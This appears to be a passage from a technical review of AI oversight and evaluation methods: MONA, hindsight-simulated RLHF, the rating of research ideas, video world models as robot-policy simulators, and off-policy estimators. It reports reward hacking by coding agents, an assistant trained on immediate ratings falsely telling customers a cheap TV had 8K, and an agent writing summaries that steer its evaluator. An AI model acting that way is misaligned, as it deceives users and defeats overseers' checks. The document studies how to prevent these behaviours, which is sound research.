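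How much performance MONA gives up depends on the overseer. Suppose the approval for a step equals the total reward that an expert could expect by taking over immediately afterwards. The MONA agent then always picks the action that would be best if the expert handled everything else. By a standard theorem of reinforcement learning, such an agent does at least as well as the expert, and if the expert is perfect, so is the agent. MONA can therefore produce an agent that outperforms its overseer, which pure imitation can't, although at each step the agent looks only one step beyond what the expert would do.

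The approval can also be imprecise. In the coding task, it didn't account for how much of the problem the tests covered, and MONA still worked. In the grid, the researchers added random noise to the approval. With a lot of noise, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task, but it still succeeded without hacking over a range of lookahead lengths.

The overseer must also decide what counts as a step. MONA does not prevent a hack that fits within a single step, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Shorter steps leave less room for such hacks but make the agent depend on approval for more of its planning. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making steps as long as the overseer can evaluate accurately. They did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, because developers could usually still notice a hack and correct the reward.

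### Showing the aftermath before asking

A MONA agent still has an incentive to win approval by persuasion, because it is rewarded for convincing the overseer that a proposal will have good results, whether or not it does.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *RLHS* how much damage judging by foresight can do in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. As a remedy, they propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating.

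The difference between the two kinds of rating has a precise form. Let s be the state of the world, such as which televisions have which features. Let z be the evaluator's state of mind after hearing the assistant's advice, and EU(s, z) the benefit that a customer in that state of mind can expect if the world is s. Then

foresight value = the average of EU(s, z) when s follows b(s | z),

hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z) when s follows P(s | w).

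Here b(s | z) is the evaluator's belief about the world after the conversation, and P(s | w) is the simulator's prediction from its own information, w. The assistant's words shape z, so they can change b, but they can't change P as long as w excludes the conversation. If the simulator is a language model, this means leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The z inside EU stays in both formulas because advice does affect customers, through what they go on to buy.

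A simulator can make many mistakes and still be useful under this condition. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a customer needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), and only the more expensive of two sets has it. The customer believes whatever the assistant says, so at the end of the chat, falsely recommending the cheap set earns at least as good a rating as honestly recommending the expensive one. Now suppose a simulator plays out the purchase without reading the chat and gets the resolution wrong one time in five. The simulated customer is satisfied with the cheap set in 20% of runs and with the expensive set in 80%, which favors honest advice by 60 percentage points. The margin would be 100 points with a perfect simulator, and it is 1 − 2e with an error rate of e. Mistakes of this kind weaken the training signal but do not reverse it unless the simulator is wrong more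 than half the time.

If the simulator uses the assistant's claim in the chat as the TV's actual resolution, almost every simulated buyer will be satisfied with the cheap TV, and the assistant is again rewarded for lying.

Leaving out the chat is not quite enough, because the simulator's errors must also be unrelated to what the assistant recommends. If the simulator wrongly gave every TV from one brand 8K resolution, training would reward the assistant for recommending that brand, even if the assistant said nothing untrue about it.

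### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated shop with ten kinds of product. In each conversation, the assistant was given the prices and eight features of three options, with some features left unspecified. The customer had one firm requirement and needed to ask about it. A large model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated what happened after the purchase and picked the more satisfactory of two conversations. For each task, the researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train assistants built on two smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

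They scored the customer's actual result. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable set costs $1,438 gets 0.77.

When ratings were collected straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell. The Llama 2 assistant finished with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average true score of −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. In a typical conversation, a customer needed a TV with 8K resolution. The listing for the cheapest TV did not mention its resolution, but the assistant said the TV had 8K, and the customer bought it.

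In the hindsight version, the simulated customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before comparing the conversations. Satisfaction ended at 0.41 and the true score at +0.18. When the researchers used Llama 2 itself as the simulator, which made the simulated outcomes less accurate, the true score was still +0.12. This fits the argument about independent errors.

They then tested two Llama 3 assistants with 200 people. Each participant received a product requirement, questioned one of the assistants, decided what to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product.

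| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have thought the two assistants equally good. People gave the second rating after seeing real information about the products, which was available because the researchers had the full list of features. The study therefore shows that training with simulated outcomes produced a more honest assistant, but it does not test whether people give good ratings when the outcome they see is simulated.

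### Where simulated hindsight goes wrong

A language model playing a customer produced all of the training labels. Liang and colleagues checked it against people on ten scenarios, with 30 participants for each, and the model's preferred shop matched the majority's every time. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about one time in eighteen.

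Even an accurate simulation can leave out information the evaluator needs. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, one at $950 and the other at $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 machine was suitable. The customer bought it, and the racks did adjust. Because the simulation followed only that purchase, the customer never learned about the cheaper machine and had no reason to complain. Discouraging this kind of omission requires simulating the alternatives as well, or at least showing the evaluator what they were.

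The simulation also has to stop at some point. If each further step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the reward for a single step can vary by at most R, Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps can distort the comparison between two policies by at most γᴺ⁺¹ · R / (1 − γ). When γ is 0.9 and N is 20, the bound is about 1.1R, while the whole future could differ by up to 10R. That seems acceptable for a television. But the bound is small only because distant consequences count for little, so it gives no assurance about a serious harm that appears late.

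A more basic difficulty is keeping the assistant's words out of the simulator's input. A television's features don't depend on what anyone says about them, but a simulator has to read a coding agent's proposal in order to simulate it. To predict what happens to the forty branches, it must read the deletion command, but it could check the branches itself instead of reading the agent's remark that they are all merged. An overseer can often separate the action from the argument for it this way, though not when the argument is the action, as in a letter to a customer or advice to a patient.

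The evaluator in the simulated shop still read both conversations in full, so pleasant wording could earn some credit that the outcome didn't justify. If the simulator and the assistant come from the same model, they probably share some misconceptions, so a simulated outcome would tend to confirm mistaken advice even with the conversation left out of the prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues cite their loan experiment as an example of how hindsight feedback can go wrong. The frozen model had to read the agent's summary to finish the case, and the agent learned to write summaries that steered it. A difference between the shop and the loan task explains much of the disagreement. In the shop, the outcome is easy to value, since the racks either adjust or they don't, and the weak point is the customer's forecast. In the loan task, the outcome itself was valued wrongly because the reward favoured decisions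 based on nationality, so a better forecast would only have delivered that faulty reward more reliably.

So an overseer who trusts the score for outcomes but not the forecasts has good reason to simulate, and one who trusts the forecasts but not the score should prefer approval. For systems much more capable than people, Farquhar and colleagues think foresight is safer, because overseers will find it increasingly hard to tell whether an impressive outcome came about in an acceptable way. They would combine it with other methods to deal with persuasive single steps.

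### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Approval is useful only if people can tell good plans from bad ones before anyone carries them out. Few studies have tested this, because it is expensive to carry out a plan just to check how well someone rated it.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran such a check in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They took 43 proposals for research on language models that expert reviewers had already rated. Human experts had written 19 of them, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. They randomly assigned the proposals to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, rated the finished projects on the same scales from 1 to 10.

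| | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher as proposals but lost that lead once the projects were carried out. With so few projects, the final difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is statistically significant on every scale. The model was early by current standards, and newer models may write proposals whose scores fall less after the work is done.

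Within each group, the first ratings were a poor guide to which ideas would work. The correlation between effectiveness ratings before and after was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. For excitement about the AI ideas it was −0.32, so proposals rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting later. These figures are imprecise, since a correlation of 0.17 from 24 ideas is compatible with anything from about −0.25 to 0.54. Reviewers also disagree with one another about finished papers, which would lower the correlation even if everyone's foresight were good. Still, these ratings would have been little help in choosing between two proposals from the same group.

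The reviewers' comments help explain why. Many who reviewed the ideas before the experiments assumed success. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", and added that the outcome was hard to predict. Almost all who reviewed them afterwards discussed the actual results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that the first group had overlooked. The first group had mostly judged how good an idea would be if it worked, without predicting whether it would. Suppose an idea would deserve an 8 if it worked and a 3 if it didn't, and has a 30% chance of working. Its expected score is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5, but a reviewer who assumes success gives it an 8. An overseer can avoid this by asking separately for the chance of success and the value of each result.

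Some of the decline had other causes. In six of the AI proposals, researchers replaced the planned human evaluation with cheaper automatic scoring, which reviewers then criticised. The result was the same without those six, though. The fall in novelty ratings is harder to explain, since running an experiment doesn't make an idea less original. Perhaps a polished proposal makes an ordinary idea sound new, and reviewers can compare the idea with earlier work more easily once they have a finished paper.

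### Agreement with experts

Running every proposal takes too long for most purposes, so researchers often test a model's judgement against expert opinion instead. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements and revise the scores. They kept only the judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs of proposals with a favourite in each. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with 77% of these choices, while Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%.

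With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance.

The result suggests that even a strong model does not reliably share the researchers' preferences, which matters to anyone who wants to use a model as a judge in their place. It doesn't show whose preferences are better, because the model was scored against the experts' foresight rather than the results of running the proposals. If the experts had picked the more successful proposal in only 70% of pairs, a model that picked it every time would agree with them only 70% of the time. Discussion and filtering increase agreement among the experts, but the experts can still agree on a proposal that would fail.

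In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with the work the same research communities published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Published work is a less subjective reference than a rating, since people had to commit time to it. But the comparison still rewards a model for predicting what researchers will try and publish, and penalizes it for a good idea that nobody pursued.

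When the reference is an experimental result, models can do much better. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same separate coding agent ran every model's experiments and reported the results, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the models saw the result of each experiment before designing the next, so they could recover from a poor guess, which an overseer labelling a plan that nobody will run cannot do.

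OpenAI has begun to test pure prediction. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's description of Bio-Probe, an evaluation that uses 21 results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and have not made public. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports it. Because the results are private, they can't have been in the model's training data. The model also has to state a probability that can be scored against the real result, which the reviewers of the 43 research ideas never had to do. The main weakness is that with only 21 experiments, the margin of error on a model's success rate would be about 20 percentage points either way.

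## Testing whether a simulator gives the outcome reality would have

An overseer who labels a simulated outcome assumes that the real run would have had the same result, success or failure. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, calls this property *outcome preservation*. If a simulated run lacks it, even a careful labeller will give the wrong label, as with the imagined maze route that passed through a wall.

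### Good pictures and correct endings

Picture quality is easier to measure than whether a simulator preserves the outcome, but a clip may end correctly or incorrectly whether it is blurred or sharp. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that photorealistic models still generate objects that appear, vanish or change shape in ways that break the laws of physics. If an object appears from nowhere inside the gripper, the clip can show a success where the real action would have failed.

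Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, studied which measurements of a video predict whether it can stand in for a real run. They recorded real robots on eight tasks and took simulated versions of the runs from more than 100 teams in a public competition. Three people compared each simulated run with the real one and scored it from 0 to 3:

| Score | Outcome | Video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Same as the real run | Faithful |
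| 2 | Same as the real run | Distorted objects or unrealistic contact |
| 1 | Different | Stable and plausible |
| 0 | Different | Badly distorted |

Entries tended to score well when objects kept the same appearance from frame to frame (a correlation of 0.88) and badly when the background was very steady (−0.45). A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background but doesn't reflect the robot's actions. Ma and colleagues also asked a vision-language model to rate how realistic the contact between robot and object looked, but its ratings correlated only weakly with the scores (−0.11).

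The human score includes points for good pictures, so part of the strong correlation is built in. An average score can also hide how often a simulator gets the outcome right. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one simulator scores 2 on 60% of runs and 0 on the rest, while another scores 3 on 10% of runs and 1 on the rest. Both average 1.2, but the first gets the outcome right in 60% of runs and the second in only 10%. An overseer who needs labels should instead count how many runs scored 2 or 3.

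### How small errors add up

A world model predicts one step, then predicts the next step from its own prediction, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. Researchers call this *compounding error*. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives an upper limit on the harm it can do.

Suppose a policy earns a reward r between 0 and 1 at each step, with later rewards discounted by a factor of g per step. The policy's value in situation s, written V(s), is the total discounted reward it can expect to earn from there. It can't exceed 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g). Let V̂(s) be the value of the same policy inside the simulator, and assume that the simulator gets the rewards right but not always the next situation, s′. Its error per step, e, is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any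 event at the next step.

1. Each value is the present reward plus the discounted value of what follows: V(s) = r + g·E_real[V(s′)] and V̂(s) = r + g·E_sim[V̂(s′)].
2. Subtract the second from the first, then add and subtract g·E_sim[V(s′)]. The gap becomes g·(E_real[V(s′)] − E_sim[V(s′)]) + g·E_sim[V(s′) − V̂(s′)].
3. The first bracket averages the same function V over two distributions that differ by at most e. Since V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − g), the bracket is at most e/(1 − g).
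4. Let D be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any situation. The last term is then at most g·D, so D ≤ g·e/(1 − g) + g·D.
5. Solving for D gives D ≤ g·e/(1 − g)².

The square is there because one wrong step can spoil the rest of the run, and a longer run has more steps where this can happen.

With g = 0.99, values run from 0 to 100. If the error per step is e = 0.001, the simulated value can be wrong by up to 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. If e = 0.01, it can be wrong by up to 99, which is almost the full range, so the bound is useless.

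For small errors, the worst case is close to the lemma's bound. For example, a robot that holds a cup forever and earns 1 at every step has a value of 100. In the simulator, it has a probability e of dropping the cup at each step and earning nothing afterwards, so its simulated value is 1/(1 − g(1 − e)). This is about 91 when e is 0.001. When e is 0.01, it is about 50, and the lemma's bound is larger than the actual error, but an error of 50 points is still far too large for comparing policies.

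Robot tests usually record only whether the task succeeded by the end. The simulated success rate can then be wrong by at most 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ over H steps. For 40 steps, that limit is about 4 percentage points when e is 0.001 and 33 points when e is 0.01.

Actual errors are often much smaller than these limits. Total variation counts every difference between the predicted and real next state, including a misplaced shadow, so for video it may be close to its maximum of 1 even when the clip ends correctly. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average. A policy that uses camera feedback can also correct a small error before it affects the outcome.

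These effects don't help much if the mistakes all favour the same outcome, or if a task depends on one brief contact, as in the near misses that Liu and colleagues' video models showed as successful grasps. They also don't help when a policy reaches unfamiliar situations. Developers usually measure prediction error on recordings of familiar behaviour, but the lemma applies only if e holds in every situation that the tested policy can reach.

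Long runs are a problem even for familiar behaviour. Ma and colleagues measured the similarity, in decibels, between generated and real frames over 40 seconds. One general-purpose video model, SVD, fell from 14 in the first eight seconds to below 9 in the next eight, and then to about 7. Another, Wan 2.1, scored 13.4 in the final eight seconds, or 17.4 after they added a memory of the first frame and earlier movements. These scores measure how closely the images match, not whether the outcome is correct, but a simulator that has lost track of which object is which is unlikely to get the outcome right except by luck.

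### Scoring robots in generated video

Since 2025, researchers have tested robot policies inside video world models and compared the results with known success rates. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) introduced an early system, now called WorldGym. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) described a version of Google DeepMind's Veo 2 video model adapted to show what four cameras around a two-armed robot would see. *OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) presented a smaller model that works for several kinds of robot. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (Alzayer, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a video model that takes footage of the robot's movements and fills in the rest of the scene.

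| Study | Who labels the generated video | What the labels were compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues | GPT-4o | A hand-built simulator, with no real success rates | Success rates far off, ranking partly right |
| Gemini Robotics Team | People | Over 1,600 real runs of eight policies | Ranking right, success rates too low |
| Ma and colleagues | Three people per run, later a trained judge model | 2,989 recorded trajectories on eight tasks | A score for each run's outcome and picture, not a policy's success rate |
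| Wu and Gao | GPT-5 | 455 real runs of seven policies | Success rates within 1.7 points on average, rank correlation 0.75 |
| Alzayer and colleagues | People | A hand-built simulator, plus 80 real demonstrations | Correlation 0.98 in the simulator, success rates too high |

Simulators generally rank policies more accurately than they estimate success rates, because an error that affects all policies alike doesn't change their order. For the same reason, simulated success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still have a large bias. Alzayer and colleagues told their labellers to fail any run in which an object moved without being touched, but the simulated success rates were still consistently too high. *WoVR+* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 over six combinations of task and policy, each with 120 real and 120 simulated runs. In a separate experiment in the same paper, however,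 401 of 500 recorded runs (80%) counted as successes, compared with 480 of 512 imagined runs (94%) from matching starting positions, which suggests that the simulator overestimates success.

Some ranking mistakes matter more than others, so the Gemini Robotics Team used a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate from any policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across all policies. If three policies really succeed 70%, 60% and 30% of the time and the simulator swaps the first two, the violations are 0.10, 0.10 and 0, which average about 0.07. Swapping the best and worst instead would give an average of about 0.37.

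Quevedo and colleagues found that a world model can greatly overestimate how often an unfamiliar policy succeeds. They first tested OpenVLA, a policy that had produced some of the world model's training data. Its true success rate was 47% to 91%, depending on the group of tasks, and the world model's estimates were 16 to 31 percentage points too low. They then added random noise to the policy's actions. With the mildest noise, the true success rate was 9%, but the world model's estimate was 50%. They think the world model is more likely to generate a false success when the actions are unlike those in its training data.

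The simulator ranked the three noise levels correctly, and the paper concludes that it preserves rankings. But it doesn't preserve the ranking between the noisy policies and the original. If the four groups of tasks count equally, the original's true success rate is about two thirds, while its average estimated rate is 42%. The noisy policy that nearly always fails has an estimated rate of 50%. These figures are imprecise, with standard errors of around 15 points, but a developer who relied on them would have chosen the wrong policy.

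Wu and Gao's close match has a different weakness. In their tests, the policy did not react to the generated video. The video model received the first frame of a real run and the robot's recorded movements, and filled in what happened to the objects. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering*, warn that recorded movements can reveal the outcome. For example, a gripper that closes completely has probably missed the object, and one that stops halfway has probably caught it. A video model could learn to rely on such signs instead of predicting contact, and the signs wouldn't be available for an action nobody has carried out. Kim and colleagues instead compute how the robot would move in an empty room if it followed the same commands. They note that even commands can reveal something about the outcome when the policy that issued them was watching the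 real scene.

With only seven policies, a correlation can also fail to show which simulator is better. Wu and Gao tried a version of their model that often distorted the gripper and the arm. Its correlation with real success rates was 0.87, slightly higher than the 0.85 of the version they recommend, although the recommended version ranked the policies better.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

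Even when a simulated run ends correctly, the judge may misread the video. Wu and Gao tested GPT-5 as a judge on 100 recordings of real robots. It recognised 33 of the 50 successes (66%) and 45 of the 50 failures (90%).

Suppose a policy truly succeeds 60% of the time. This judge passes 66% of its successes and 10% of its failures, so the policy's score is

0.60 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.436.

Someone who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards by subtracting the share of failures it passes and dividing by the difference between the two pass rates:

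(0.436 − 0.10) / (0.66 − 0.10) = 0.60.

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

For a true success rate p, the score is 0.10 + 0.56p. The score rises with p, so even a strict judge can rank policies correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them, although a real difference of 10 points shrinks to 5.6. If the error rates differ between policies, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose policy A succeeds 60% of the time but often blocks the camera, so the judge passes only half of its successes. Policy B succeeds 50% of the time in plain view, and the judge passes 80% of its successes. If the judge also passes 10% of each policy's failures, A scores 0.34 and B scores 0.45.

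Given this formula, Wu and Gao's average gap of 1.7 points seems surprisingly small. The judge's error is 0.10 − 0.44p, which is zero only when a policy succeeds about 23% of the time. Either most of the seven policies had true success rates near 23%, or the video model generated too many successes and the judge rejected about as many. In the second case, the match is partly luck and may not hold for better policies.

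The correction is only as precise as the error rates. With 50 successes in the test, the judge's true recognition rate could be between about 52% and 78%. The corrected estimate for the example policy would be 80% if the rate were 52%, and 49% if it were 78%.

A more serious problem is that these rates came from real recordings, while the judge has to label generated video. Wan and colleagues describe an evaluation of GE-Sim 2.0 in which the same judge was eight points less accurate on generated video than on recordings of the same tasks. The GE-Sim researchers attribute the drop to visual errors introduced by the world model. Kim and colleagues found a larger drop with GPT-5.4 as the judge, from 81.6% accuracy on original clips to about 65% on the generated versions. Some of that drop comes from generated clips that end wrongly, and some from clips that the judge misreads.

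In a second test, Kim and colleagues' judge watched generated versions of 50 successes and 50 failures, and passed only 18 of the successes (36%) and 2 of the failures (4%). A physics simulator supplied the true outcomes. If Wu and Gao's labels had the same error rates on generated video, the policy that succeeds 60% of the time would score 0.60 × 0.36 + 0.40 × 0.04 = 0.232. Correcting this with the rates from real recordings gives (0.232 − 0.10) / 0.56, or about 0.24, which is barely higher than the uncorrected score. Correcting it with the rates for generated video gives (0.232 − 0.04) / (0.36 − 0.04) = 0.60.

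Developers should compare the label on each generated video with what happened in the matching real run. Error rates measured this way include the simulator's mistakes as well as the judge's. But they apply only to similar policies and scenes, because the simulator's mistakes can change direction when the behaviour changes, as they did with Quevedo and colleagues' noisy policies.

Training a judge on generated video should help. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision-language model on their human scores, and it then gave the same score as people on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. It was within one point on 99.2%, but a one-point error can still be serious, because the step from 1 to 2 on their scale separates a wrong outcome from a right one.

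### A test before relying on the labels

A developer can test a simulator in roughly this order. The examples come from robotics, but the same steps would work for a model that predicts the effects of commands on a computer.

The test should run the same cases in the simulator and in reality. Each simulated run should start from the first image of a real one, with the policy responding to the generated images instead of replaying recorded movements. The simulator's training data should exclude these real runs. It also helps to repeat some of the real runs, because policies and real robots both behave a little differently each time. If a policy succeeds half the time from the same starting position, even a perfect simulator will often disagree with a single real run.

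Having a person and the judge model label the generated videos separately, before either sees the real outcome, helps show whether an error comes from the judge or the simulator. If their labels differ, the judge has probably mislabelled the video. If their labels match each other but not the real run, the error is more likely in the simulator, and a better judge won't fix it.

Comparing only success rates can hide wrong labels, because false successes and false failures cancel out. If 100 of 200 real runs succeed, and the simulator turns 15 of those successes into failures and 15 of the failures into successes, the simulated success rate is still 50%, but 15% of the labels are wrong. This may be acceptable for comparing policies, and developers can even use the paired real and simulated runs to adjust the average from a much larger set of simulated runs. It is more worrying if the labels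 will train a policy, since World-Gymnast's arithmetic showed how strongly one false success can affect training.

**Rare failures need a separate test.** If a robot fails once in a hundred runs, a simulator that always shows success is right 99% of the time but useless for safety. Collecting 30 failures by waiting for them would take about 3,000 real runs. Even if the simulator reproduced all 30, it could be missing up to about 10% of such failures, at the usual 95% confidence level. Developers therefore need to cause failures deliberately, using cheap or harmless objects.

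The Gemini Robotics Team edited images to add hazards and watched what the policy did in the simulator. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand on the way to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard. The team then rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. This shows that the simulator can correctly predict unsafe behavior. Measuring how much unsafe behavior it misses would require real tests of scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely.

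**Each kind of unfamiliar scene needs its own test.** The same team changed the background, added small or large toys, or replaced the object the robot had to pick up, and then recreated the edited scenes in the real world. For their best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would matter least and a new object most. The correlation between simulated and real success rates across the four changes was 0.86. New objects were hard for all five policies, so that part of the test barely distinguished between them. A combined average would have hidden this. Unfamiliar policies also need their own test, and adding noise to a known policy, as Quevedo and colleagues did, is an easy way to start.

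**A simulator should be tested again whenever it changes.** Even a change meant only to make it faster can alter the results. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three robot policies on 17 tasks inside several video models. These models generate each stretch of video by removing noise in several passes, and using fewer passes makes them faster. With only two passes, some of the models ranked a policy called Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA ranked higher on real robots.

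## Estimating untried actions from records of past ones

A developer without a trustworthy simulator may still have a log of what an older system did and how each case turned out. Off-policy evaluation can use that log to estimate a new version's average success, which helps the developer decide whether to deploy it. Most of the methods come from medicine and internet advertising, where trying out a policy on real people is risky or expensive.

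### A hundred logged decisions

Suppose a coding agent can respond to a failed build by writing a small patch (A) or undoing the latest change (B). The agent's old version picks at random, with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B. In a log of 100 decisions, it chose A 90 times and fixed the build 72 times, and chose B 10 times and fixed it 6 times. The new version would choose B 90% of the time.

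The old version succeeded in 78% of cases, but that figure reflects mostly A. *Importance sampling* corrects the proportions by giving each logged decision a weight:

V_IS = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · rᵢ, with wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ).

Here rᵢ is the outcome of decision i, b(a | x) is the probability that the old policy takes action a in situation x, and π(a | x) is the same probability for the new policy. Each A gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and each B gets 0.9/0.1 = 9. The estimate is

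(72 × 1/9 + 6 × 9) / 100 = 0.62.

Nearly all of this number comes from the ten Bs, and one more success among them would have raised it by 0.09. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², measures how much the weights reduce its precision. Here it is 100² / 811, or about 12, so the 100 logged decisions give roughly as much information as a dozen trials of the new version.

Importance sampling is also sensitive to how often the old version happened to choose B. In another hundred decisions, it might choose B 15 times. If 9 of those succeed, along with 68 of the 85 A choices, the success rates are the same as before, but the estimate rises to 0.89. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by 100, which gives 0.61.

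The weights require the old policy's probabilities, so it is wise to record them when the policy acts. Otherwise they have to be estimated later. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a pilot with 23 logged sessions, in which the developers trained classifiers to estimate how likely the old policy had been to choose each tool and each style of reply. For tools, the estimates differed from the actual frequencies by 16 percentage points on average. An error of that size could halve the weight of an action that the old policy took 10% of the time. The paper does not claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations.

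### A model of the outcomes, and a correction

The *direct method* needs no weights. It fits a model q̂(x, a) that predicts the outcome of each action in each situation, then averages the predictions over what the new policy would do:

V_DM = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · q̂(xᵢ, a).

The simplest model for the failed builds uses each action's observed success rate, which again gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62. Real situations differ, so the model has to generalise. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, point out that developers usually fit the model without regard to the new policy. The model may then be accurate for A, which makes up most of the log, but poor for B, which the new policy usually chooses. If it wrongly predicts a 90% success rate for B, the estimate rises to 0.89.

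The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the weighted difference between real and predicted outcomes:

V_DR = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · q̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ · (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

With the faulty model, the estimate starts at 0.89. The model predicted 9 successes from the ten Bs, but there were only 6. The correction is therefore 9 × (6 − 9) / 100 = −0.27, which brings the estimate back to 0.62.

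The estimator also works when the model is right but the weights are wrong. To prove this for a single situation, let q(a) be the true average outcome of action a, and let b̂(a) be the probability that the developer believes the old policy gave that action.

1. On average, a logged decision contributes Σ π(a)·q̂(a) + Σ b(a)·[π(a)/b̂(a)]·[q(a) − q̂(a)].
2. The true value of the new policy is Σ π(a)·q(a).
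3. Subtracting the second from the first leaves an error of Σ π(a) · [q̂(a) − q(a)] · [1 − b(a)/b̂(a)].

Every term multiplies the model's error by the error in the probabilities, so the sum is zero if either one is correct throughout. The proof assumes that the developer fitted the model on separate data. Suppose the developer of the coding agent also misremembers B's logging probability as 20%:

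| Model's success rate for B | Believed probability of B in the log | Importance sampling | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (right) | 10% (right) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 90% (wrong) | 10% (right) | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 60% (right) | 20% (wrong) | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 90% (wrong) | 20% (wrong) | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.755 |

Even with correct probabilities, a good model reduces noise. When B comes up 15 times instead of 10, the doubly robust estimate stays at 0.62. Over many logs like this one, its standard error would be about 0.14, compared with 0.21 for plain importance sampling.

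Dudík and colleagues tested all three methods on nine public classification datasets. They hid the result of every answer except one chosen at random, then compared each estimate with the true value calculated from the full data. The direct method was badly biased because its linear model fitted poorly. The other two were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates had the smaller error.

### Ten decisions in a row

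An agent usually makes many decisions in one run, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose each run has ten choices between A and B, with the same probabilities as before. A run of ten As has a weight of (1/9)¹⁰, or about 0.0000000003, and a run of ten Bs has a weight of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The new policy would most often produce nine Bs and one A, a mix that appears in about one in 111 million logged runs. Roughly 1.2 billion logged runs would be as informative as a single run of the new policy.

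Policies that resemble each other are much easier to compare. If the old policy picks A 50% of the time and the new one 60%, then 100 logged runs of ten steps are about as informative as 68 runs of the new policy. If each run has 100 steps, they are only as informative as two. *Per-decision* importance sampling helps by weighting each reward only by the choices made up to that point, but it makes no difference when the only reward is success or failure at the end.

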